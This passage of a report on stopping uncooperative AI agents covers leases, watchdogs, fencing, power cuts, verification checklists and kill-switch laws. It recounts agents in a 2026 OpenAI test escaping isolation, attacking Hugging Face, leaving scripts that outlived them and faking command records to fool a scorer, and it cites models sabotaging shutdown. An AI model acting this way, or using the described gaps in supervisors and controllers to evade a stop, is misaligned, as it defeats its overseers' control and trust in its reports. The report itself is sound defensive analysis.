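A lease is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. If every agent needs a current lease to run, an agent that loses contact with the coordinator stops when its lease expires. The idea goes back to a 1989 paper by Gray and Cheriton. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites that paper among the existing ways to limit an agent's access.

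Suppose the coordinator grants 30-second leases and each supervisor requests a renewal every ten seconds. To stop all the agents, the coordinator sends a stop order and refuses further renewals. If the order never reaches server 17, the supervisor there still can't renew its lease, so it kills the control group when the lease expires.

The coordinator has to allow for clock errors before it treats the lease as expired. Let $L$ be the length of the lease and $\rho$ the largest fraction by which either clock can run fast or slow. The supervisor counts $L$ seconds from the moment it sent its last successful request. If its clock is slow, that takes up to $L/(1-\rho)$ real seconds. The coordinator's clock may be fast, so the coordinator has to count to

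$$W = L\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For a 30-second lease and a clock error of 1%, which is much worse than normal for a computer, $W$ is about 30.6 seconds. If killing the control group can take another five seconds, the coordinator should wait about 36 seconds in total. It can start counting when it grants the last lease, because the supervisor started counting slightly earlier.

Counting seconds is safer than using the time of day. If the lease were valid "until 12:00:30" and server 17's clock were two minutes slow, the agent could run for two extra minutes.

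A shorter lease limits the damage but makes network faults more disruptive. An agent that deletes five emails a second can delete about 180 in 36 seconds and about 3,000 during a ten-minute lease. But with 30-second leases, a 40-second failure of the coordinator stops all 40 agents, including those doing useful work.

The lease also depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor has frozen, or an agent with administrator rights has killed it, nothing on server 17 enforces the expiry. Even a working supervisor can enforce the expiry late. For example, a cloud provider may pause a virtual machine for a minute while moving it to other hardware. When the machine resumes, the agent may send another request before the supervisor notices that the lease has expired.

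### Watchdogs, fencing and power

A hardware watchdog, the restart timer mentioned earlier, can restart the server if the supervisor freezes. If the supervisor resets a 15-second watchdog only while its lease is valid, the server restarts within 15 seconds of the last reset. The operator has to make sure the agent doesn't start again when the server does. An agent with administrator rights may also be able to reset the timer or switch it off.

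Fencing means blocking a machine believed dead from changing anything, and doing so before another machine takes over its work. One method uses a fencing token, a number that the agent's machine must include with every write to storage.

Suppose the coordinator gives server 17 the number 33. To fence off the server, the coordinator tells the storage system to accept only writes numbered 34 or higher. If server 17 reconnects an hour later and sends a write numbered 33, the storage system rejects it. This works even if the supervisor is frozen and the server's clock is wrong.

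In a common version of this method, the storage system raises its minimum only when a replacement machine sends a write with a higher number. In an emergency stop there may be no replacement, which would leave 33 valid, so the coordinator has to raise the minimum itself and wait for confirmation. It should also sign the numbers, so that an agent can't get past the minimum by putting 35 on its next request.

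The storage system has to check the number on every write. A company can build this check into its own database, but an outside code host or bank may not offer it. The five-minute access tokens described earlier are a partial substitute, because they work like a lease that the outside service enforces.

The operator can also cut server 17's power. Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that can switch the main one off. A remotely controlled power socket can cut the power from outside the server. Both methods work regardless of what the server's operating system does.

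The operator still needs to confirm that the power is off. A report of "off" from the controller is good evidence, but a missing reply isn't, because the controller may have lost power or its connection. The controller also has to be out of the agent's reach, because software with administrator rights on the server can sometimes change the controller's settings.

| Method | When it takes effect in the example | What still depends on the agent's machine |
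|---|---|---|
| Lease enforced by the supervisor | About 36 seconds after the last renewal | A working supervisor and a reasonably accurate clock |
| Lease with a 15-second watchdog | About 46 seconds after the last renewal | A working watchdog that the agent can't reset or disable |
| Five-minute token | When the token expires | Nothing, if the service checks the expiry time |
| Fencing token | When the storage system confirms the new minimum | Nothing, if the storage system checks every write |
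| Power cut | When the power is off | Nothing, if the agent can't reach the power control |

Fencing the storage and cutting the power work well together, because the fence protects data until the power is off, and the power cut also stops work that doesn't use that storage. When the operator can't reach a server, these measures are much better grounds for recording it as stopped than unanswered messages, however many there are.

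### Work that the agents have passed on

Switching off all 40 servers would not stop work that the agents had already passed to other systems. Stanford Law School criticises a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley, for overlooking this and treating a shutdown as if it ended a single entity.

An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. If a sub-agent runs on another company's service, the operator usually has to ask that service to cancel it. Two widely used protocols for this kind of work, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, treat cancellation as cooperative, according to Zhu and Wang. A reply that confirms a cancellation may therefore mean only that the service will try to stop the sub-agent.

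Scheduled jobs are easier to find if the operator controls every schedule they could be in. Queued work is less obvious, because many queues reassign a job if its worker doesn't confirm in time that it has finished. If the operator kills a worker halfway through a job, the queue may start the same job on another machine, so the operator should pause the queue before killing the workers.

An in-flight action can finish without the agent. If the agent has told a payment system to pay an invoice, the payment can go through after every server running the agent is off.

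Which agents an operator can stop depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can order every agent to stop only if it governs all of them. If it passes work to a partner's agent, the two organisations need to agree in advance who will stop that agent and how they will confirm that it stopped.

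### Accounting for work in transit

Checking each machine separately can miss work that is moving between them. Suppose server 3 sends a job to server 8 and then reports that it has no work left. Server 8 also reports that it has none, because the job hasn't arrived yet. Both reports are true, but a moment later server 8 starts the job.

Computer scientists call the general problem termination detection. Zhu and Wang cite work from the 1980s, including a method by Dijkstra and Scholten and message-counting methods by Mattern. A computation has finished only when every process is idle and no message that could wake one is still in transit. For agents, that isn't enough, because every process can be idle while a job is scheduled to start at two in the morning.

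Zhu and Wang therefore propose checking whether a particular authorisation can still cause anything to happen. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

1. A central record marks the authorisation as ended, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every system that could carry out an action installs a fence against requests that depend on the old authorisation.
3. Each system accounts for the tasks, keys, queue entries and schedules it holds under that authorisation.
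4. A verifier matches every job that one system sent with a record that another accepted or rejected it, or that it expired.

The verifier returns one of three results: the authorisation can no longer cause actions, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. Having three results is better than the `terminated` field in Microsoft's toolkit, which has to record an unanswered request as "false".

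The procedure also deals with shared agents. Suppose teams A and B both use an agent that publishes software, and the operator wants to stop only team A's work. Killing the agent would interrupt team B, but leaving it running could let team A's jobs continue under team B's permission. Zhu and Wang let a job continue only if team B's authorisation is sufficient by itself and the system records the switch to that authorisation without changing what the job does.

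In the tests, an action that the agent had already scheduled still went through in two runs with only a cancellation and in one run that ended the authorisation centrally but had no fence. The action failed in the two runs that ended the authorisation centrally and had a fence. A fence also blocked it after a restart and when an outdated process tried to complete it. All 17 test cases came out as planned, which is evidence that the design works as intended. But the tests used no real outside providers, so they don't show that today's services support it.

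Some services offer no way to list their pending work or reject old requests. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can give a reliable answer about such a service. Suppose the service could hold either nothing from the agent or one delayed job, and both cases look the same from outside. A verifier that answers "stopped" is wrong if the delayed job exists, while one that never answers "stopped" can't confirm a stop even when nothing is left. The operator should record the result as unknown, as with server 17.

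### Undoing what the agent did

After a stop, the operator may want to reverse actions that have already taken effect. The usual approach, which Microsoft's toolkit also uses, is to run compensating steps, such as cancelling a reservation. It goes back to Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987). These steps don't necessarily restore the earlier state. If an agent reserved ten hotel rooms, cancelling the reservations frees the rooms, but another customer may have gone elsewhere in the meantime.

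A payment is harder to undo once it has completed. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that a business would have to check whether a payment instruction was still pending, could still be stopped or had completed. The business may be able to cancel a pending payment without loss, but a completed one needs a refund, which may require the recipient's agreement. If the recipient was a fraudster who has already withdrawn the money, seeking a refund is still the correct compensating step, but it recovers nothing.

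Sent messages are often harder to undo. An operator can delete the agent's copy of an email and send a correction, but a recipient who has read a confidential price list still knows the prices. If the recipient has forwarded the email or acted on it, the company has to deal with those consequences separately.

Compensation should wait until the agent can no longer repeat the action. If an operator refunds a payment while a retry is still in the queue, the retry may send the payment again. Giving each payment a unique identifier lets the payment system recognise the retry as a duplicate. The person or program doing the clean-up needs separate credentials, since the agent's should no longer work.

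### Coordinated shutdown

Lu describes a procedure called coordinated shutdown for places where researchers test AI agents. It relies on the protected record mentioned earlier, which covers each agent's work, any delegated tasks, and the permissions those tasks use. The agents must not be able to change the shutdown controls either.

When someone orders a stop, a controller uses the record to find related work. It cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If another agent has already used those instructions to start other work, that work may have to stop too.

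Before stopping the agent, the controller has to disable any task that the agent's disappearance would trigger. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement should take over before the agent stops. These steps take planning, so they are poorly suited to stopping an agent that is already deleting files.

An independent verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. In the coding example, every agent process could have ended while the queue still held a job or the code host still accepted the token. Before anyone restarts the tests, Lu recommends checking the configuration and any saved state the agents will reuse.

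The procedure depends on the record. If an agent started a sub-agent through an unrecorded route, the controller won't look for it. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to stop a wider group of programs, including unrelated ones. The systems involved must also support cancellation and revocation. Even then, the operator can stop only work under their control and may not be able to undo a change on another organisation's system. Lu presents the procedure as a design and reports no measurements of how well it works.

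### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had to stop a large group of agents in July 2026, after some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, they ran with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 that should have been isolated used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the data, but they also traced a random sample of 100 messages. The sample suggested that the agents in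 their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although the dataset contained only slightly more than 90% of that activity because of gaps in the transcripts.

OpenAI had stopped related activity once before. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same type of test, but the staff on call advised that the run need not stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By late the next day, new agents had set up the main message board used in the attack, even though OpenAI had erased the messages on the earlier one.

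| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reached the public internet and set up the message board |
| 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 | Many agents stopped at the same moment |
| 13 | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
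| 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and began containment |
| 23 | Staff reported that all workloads using the research model's family had stopped |
| 29 | OpenAI found and stopped another model from that family |

A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI recognised that its own agents were probably responsible. A fast kill switch wouldn't have helped during that week, because nobody knew to use it on these agents.

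The agents that stopped on 12 July included the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped together and the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget. But other agents continued, and the message board has entries dated as late as 19 July.

Some work also outlasted the agent that began it. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. That second agent then directed hundreds of others. Agents left scripts that kept sending information back to the board after the agents had ended. A list of running agents would not have included those scripts.

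When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, one of them mistook the error it received for a temporary overload and planned to wait until the service recovered. It might have carried on if its access had come back, so locking it out was not a substitute for ending it.

In the first hours of containment on 20 July, OpenAI staff ended six pods that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made. OpenAI also blocked the test from running again and initially cut off all outbound network access from its research containers. It began rebuilding the affected cluster of machines instead of trusting a clean-up of the old one.

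A report that every workload has stopped can be wrong if no one has verified it. Staff reported on 23 July that every workload in the model's family had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version that was receiving little traffic. Searching for heavy activity can easily miss a model with little traffic. Comparing a full inventory of deployed models with the list of confirmed stops is more likely to find it.

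The agents' records would have been poor evidence that they had stopped. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the record of a command, about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The fakes were small tests, apparently meant to fool an automated scorer. Still, an operator shouldn't accept a transcript that ends with a shutdown command as proof that the command ran.

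### Practising the stop

A stand-down drill tests these procedures before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire argues that organisations should run the drill on agents working as a team, and should give agents no access to systems until they pass. The incident at OpenAI supports testing agents together, because stopping one agent there could leave another agent with its project.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for companies that run broadband networks. An employee asks a test agent to carry out several harmless, simulated actions, including a message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

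Disconnecting one machine during the drill would also be useful, because it tests whether the machine's agent stops without receiving the order, which is when leases, watchdogs and fencing matter. The operator could also kill a worker halfway through a queued job to see whether the job starts again elsewhere.

The drill needs a time limit for each action. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives the example of a military logistics system that acknowledges a stop command while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments past the deadline for safe cancellation. A stop that takes ten minutes may be acceptable when an agent is writing a report but useless when it is making a payment that becomes final after two minutes.

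The UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during its own agent tests on 28 July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. Its test was much smaller than OpenAI's, so this doesn't show that the institute was better prepared. But an operator could time a drill the same way, from the first alert to the last confirmed stop.

The operator also has to keep checking for long enough. If a queue retries failed jobs after 15 minutes, a clean result after five minutes is weak evidence that no job will be retried.

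### A checklist for "stopped"

An operator can use this checklist in a drill or an emergency. If nobody can make the observation for a row, the result for that row is "unknown", even if all the other rows are clear.

| Claim | Observation that would support it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives no more requests | The provider's log shows no calls from any of the agents' keys after the stop | The chat window has closed |
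| The processes on a reachable machine have ended | The supervisor reads from the kernel that the control group is empty | The stop handler returned |
| An unreachable machine is off | The power controller reports that the power is off | The machine doesn't reply, or Kubernetes no longer lists the pod |
| An unreachable machine can't change stored data | The storage system confirms the new minimum and rejects a test write with the old number | The lease should have expired |
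| The credentials no longer work | Each service refuses a harmless test request with each credential | The issuer's page shows the token as revoked |
| The sub-agents have stopped | Every sub-agent in the launch records has a confirmed end on the machine where it ran | The parent agent has ended, or a service acknowledged the cancellation |
| No queued work remains | The queue shows no waiting, running or delayed jobs, and every job sent has a recorded outcome | All the workers are idle |
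| No scheduled work remains | Every timetable and cloud account the agents could use contains no job of theirs | Nothing is running now |
| In-flight actions have finished | The receiving system shows each action as completed, cancelled or rejected | The agent that sent them has stopped |
| An action has been reversed | The affected system shows the result, such as a refund that has arrived | The compensating step has started |
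| The agents won't restart | Automatic restarts are off, and a check after the longest retry delay finds nothing new | The first check was clear |

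## Do laws and standards require a stop that works without the agent's cooperation?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act proposed in the US Congress expressly requires a stop that works without the agent's cooperation. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually stop the model without its cooperation. But the rest of the agent may run on a customer's machines, and these laws and proposals mostly don't cover that part.

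Three questions help compare laws and standards: who must be able to stop what, whether the stop must work on a system that doesn't cooperate, and whether anyone has to test the stop or prove that it works.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems that screen job applicants. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must build it so that people can oversee it during use and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state." An ordinary coding agent would not normally fall into this category.

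The safe state matters most when software controls something physical. If an AI system runs the pumps at a waterworks, killing it at the wrong moment could leave a valve open, so a good stop closes the valve first. A handler inside the program is the obvious way to do that, but Article 14 doesn't specify what the stop button must do if the handler hangs. A careful provider would add a separate controller that closes the valve and then cuts off the software.

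Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must have it checked against the Act's requirements, including Article 14. For most uses on the Act's list, the provider may do this check itself. Article 14 doesn't require a test in which the software has frozen or an attacker has taken it over.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

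### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face became public. The details here come from a copy dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so they didn't draft the bill in response to it.

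The bill would apply to a company that offers an AI system through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

Such a company would have to be able to do four things:

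- stop the model from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the technology down.

For the coding agent, this means the model provider must be able to cut off the developer's account. The developer's own company, which runs the harness and the test runner on its servers, would have no duty unless it met the thresholds itself. The bill's definition of an AI system includes tools that use AI to operate autonomously, so a provider that hosts the whole agent might also have to be able to stop the harness. The bill does not specifically require anyone to revoke the agent's tokens at the code host or cancel its scheduled jobs.

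Under the bill, a "covered incident" includes a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding an action from a shutdown mechanism. But the duty is only to maintain a technical capability, and the bill doesn't require that capability to work despite such resistance. More detailed shutdown standards would be voluntary and due 180 days after the bill became law, 90 days later than the rule requiring the capability.

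#### What happens after an emergency order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage, concealment, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Loss of control has no minimum amount of harm, so a fairly small incident could qualify, although the order would have to be proportionate.

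The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, activity data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is stricter than accepting the company's word, though the Secretary could meet the requirement by checking data that the company supplies.

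If the company received an order on Monday at noon, it would have until Wednesday at noon to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its AI would owe a full year of those earnings after 25 days.

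The bill doesn't expressly require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. It also excuses a technical defect that the company fixes within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests the switch could first discover a defect when it receives an order, and could then argue that it has 30 days to fix it.

#### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

It's unclear whether the bill covers what OpenAI's agents did, because a covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill's definition of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) requires a controlled environment. The drafters could settle this by limiting the exemption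 to activity that stays inside the test environment.

The deadline for reporting an incident is also long, since a company would have 15 days after becoming aware of one. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report could have arrived as late as 4 August. By then OpenAI had found and stopped the last model it is known to have missed.

The U.S. House of Representatives has published the bill as introduced, but it isn't law. By 5 October 2026, PolicyRisk listed at least 11 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no roll-call votes.

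### Two other bills in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September 2026, is less direct. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that nobody can see the agents running in US networks or verify who built them, which makes them harder to stop. Standards could help, for example by giving every agent an identity that network owners can check. NIST would decide whether to include a forced stop, and companies can normally ignore its standards unless a law or contract makes them binding.

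Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. He said it was meant to keep humans in control of complex AI systems, a description that could cover anything from a button on a screen to a power switch. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same name.

### California's order and the recommendations that followed

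In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers of certain large models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but they would not be required to have that ability.

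On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. It directed officials to recommend by 16 November how state law should change, including whether it should require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with independent organisations continually checking that the switch works. The order itself doesn't require companies to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

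The resulting report recommends that companies be required to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the state's power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its system.

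California's proposal would let officials act before any harm occurred. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control. The emergency power in the draft federal bill applies only after an incident, although the bill counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is harmed. In California, an order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. The state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed, whereas the federal bill has no rule on when an order ends.

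California's proposal is stronger than the federal bill on testing because it would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. Stopping a model that is working normally is weak evidence that the switch would work in an emergency, so the inspector should also test the switch on a system that ignores the order to stop.

The inspectors also need to be independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The report suggests officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who tests them. The state doesn't have to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation until May 2027, so if lawmakers made the switch mandatory early that year, there might be nobody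 qualified to check it.

The report also proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Under that deadline, the state could have learned of an incident like OpenAI's by 22 July, while it still had time to issue an order.

None of this is binding yet. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

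### Berkeley's advice on agents

The NCSC's interim advice on agents is closer to what an operator needs than any of these bills, because it covers the agent's network access as well as the model. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has also published guidance specifically on agents, the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which extends NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

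According to Stanford Law School's summary, the profile recommends automatic shutdowns when an agent crosses set thresholds, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards that prevent agents from getting around a shutdown. The Stanford critic objects that the profile assumes the problem these controls are meant to solve is already solved, because it doesn't explain how they would keep working if an agent tried to get around them.

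This criticism is only partly fair. By the critic's own account, the profile treats agents as untrusted and cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, so it evidently wasn't written on the assumption that agents always cooperate. But it seems to lack engineering detail on how to stop an agent that doesn't cooperate. A company could install a registered handler, add a warning against tampering with it, and believe it had followed the advice.

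The critic makes a better point about human checkpoints. The profile suggests pausing for human review after a set number of calls to other software, for example. If the limit is 100 calls and the agent deletes a customer database on the twelfth, the review comes too late. The critic would instead require approval before each sensitive action.

That recommendation comes from the critic's own catalogue of 48 controls, which the article promotes. The catalogue's kill switch offers an immediate stop, a saved copy of the agent's state and a log that nobody can alter. The article doesn't explain how that switch would stop an agent that doesn't cooperate, either.

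### Should the law require a shutdown capability?

The main argument for a mandate is that companies may otherwise not build a switch or check that it works. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter says no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Organisations that use agents aren't well prepared either. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals reported no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in this finding, but a common lack of testing is easy to believe.

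Supporters also expect commercial benefits. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio thinks clear rules would make organisations more willing to invest in AI. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects customers to rely less on vendors' promises and more on controls they can verify. That benefit depends on independent tests, because without them customers would still have to trust vendors' claims that they comply with the law.

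Barlet also worries that if a model suddenly became unavailable, every business process built on it could fail overnight. Guccione thinks small companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both the federal bill and California's report allow partial measures to limit the damage. Under the federal bill, these could include slowing the model down or moving essential operations to an earlier version.

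Switching to an earlier model would keep a hospital's software running, but that model may also follow any malicious instructions still in an agent's conversation. If the provider can identify the account responsible, suspending it is a better first step.

Attackers might also try to seize the switch, since anyone who could trigger it could interrupt thousands of businesses at once. Under both proposals, officials would send an order and the company would carry it out, so an attacker would have to break into the company's controls or forge a convincing order. The company could confirm each order through a separate channel and require two employees to approve a full shutdown. This would add a few minutes, which seems acceptable for a service with millions of users, as long as one employee can still suspend a single account immediately.

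The hardest problem is copies of a model outside the developer's control. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. If a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, switching off the developer's servers leaves those copies running. The federal bill might not cover a company that only offers weights for download, because it applies to technology offered through an interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.

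A mandate would still be useful for models that only their developers host, because every agent using such a model depends on the developer's servers. When a copy of a model runs elsewhere, the power to stop it lies with whoever controls the machine, and the federal bill's revenue threshold would exempt most of those people.

### The texts compared

| Text and status | Who must be able to stop what? | Must it work without cooperation? | Must anyone test or prove it? |
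|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14: law, with duties applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state | Not expressly | The provider must assess compliance before sale, usually by itself |
| AI Kill Switch Act: bill, with no roll-call vote listed by 5 October 2026 | Large AI companies must be able to stop their models and cut off users | Not expressly, though sabotage of a shutdown counts as an incident | The government must verify compliance after an order; no express duty to test beforehand |
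| AI Emergency Button Act: House bill introduced; fast-track of a separate Senate bill blocked | Unclear from Kean's description | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stop Rogue AI Act: bill introduced | No direct duty described; NIST would write standards for controlling agents | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards |
| California's recommendations: not binding; need legislation | Developers must be able to shut down large models, and the state could order it | Not expressly | Yes, developers must demonstrate it, with independent checks |
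| Berkeley profile: voluntary | Organisations should be able to shut down their agents | Yes in aim, since it recommends safeguards against circumvention | No binding duty |
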